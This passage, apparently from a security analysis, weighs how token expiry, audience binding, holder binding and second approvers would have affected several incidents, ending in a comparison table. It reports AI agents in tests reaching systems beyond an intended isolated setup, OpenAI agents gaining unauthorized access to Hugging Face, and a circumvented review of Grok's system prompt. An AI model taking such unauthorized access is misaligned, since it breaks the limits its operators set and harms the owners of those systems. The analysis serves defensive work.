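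A second approver at the three companies would have had no request to approve. At Irregular, having a second person check before the test that the connection was closed and that nobody owned the target's name might have prevented all three entries. That person would have had to test the connection itself, because the plan marked the test as isolated. Irregular's tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta led to similar incidents, so one careful check of the common setup might have prevented several.

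In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In an attack of that kind, expiry, audience binding and holder binding limit what an agent can do with a credential it has found, but they don't stop it from exploiting a software flaw that lets it in without one.

### Grok's instructions, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, without needing to steal a token. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. For hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorized, that the new prompt told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had circumvented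 the company's review process for prompts.

xAI's promise to stop employees from changing prompts without review suggests that an employee made the change with a valid login. If so, a short-lived token would not have prevented it, because the change needed only one request. Audience binding and holder binding would not have prevented it either, because the employee was using their own credential at the right service.

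xAI already had a review process that was supposed to provide a second approver, but nothing stopped an unreviewed prompt from running. If the servers had compared the digest of each new prompt with one that two people had signed, the altered prompt would not have reached users, unless the same employee could also reconfigure the servers.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Both could shorten an incident of this kind. Neither would stop the first harmful answers, and someone who can change the live prompt without review might leave the published copy as it was.

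### Comparing the verdicts

These verdicts can't show what share of all incidents a control would prevent, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it, and companies have reasons not to. Gulf News reports that Google at first chose to keep the Gemini events private because they had caused no damage. Organizations rarely report attacks that a control stops, but METR did describe a second campaign against it, in May 2026. Attackers tried stolen passwords, token requests and phishing, and METR found no sign that they reached any private data.

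The selection also favors some controls over others. All five credential cases involve a copied secret or token, so expiry and holder binding have more chances to help than they would in a sample of honest mistakes or hijacked agents. The selection may also understate the value of audience binding, which looks nearly useless here. If one service replays a token at another, the attack may be hard to recognize afterwards because the second service's log shows an ordinary call with a genuine token.

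The table gives the inferred effect of each control on its own. "Short lifetime" covers the credential the attacker obtained, including refresh tokens and application secrets.

| Incident | Short lifetime (inference) | Audience binding (inference) | Holder binding (inference) | Second approver (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Prevented, if the refresh tokens had expired before August 8; otherwise no difference | No difference | Prevented, if renewal needed a key the attackers could not use | Reduced, if bulk exports needed approval |
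| Five-minute vault theft, disclosed November 2026 | Prevented, if the application's secret had already expired; otherwise no difference | No difference | Prevented, if a protected key had replaced the secret | Probably no difference |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Little difference once the attackers had planted new secrets | Reduced, if each customer had a separately stored credential | Prevented, unless the attackers controlled ConnectWise's servers | Reduced: no new administrators or secrets |
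| METR's model key, March 2026 | Little difference, because the attacker could return to the server | No difference | Slightly reduced | Prevented, if a reviewer had found the flaw before the site went public |
| Gemini test, May 2026: credentials in public code | Prevented, almost certainly | Probably no difference | Prevented, unless the key was public too | Prevented, if someone had checked the test's isolation |
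| Gemini test, May 2026: guessed password | No difference | No difference | Prevented, if the login also required a physical key | Prevented, if someone had checked the test's isolation |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | No difference | No difference | No difference | Prevented, if the servers had enforced the approval |
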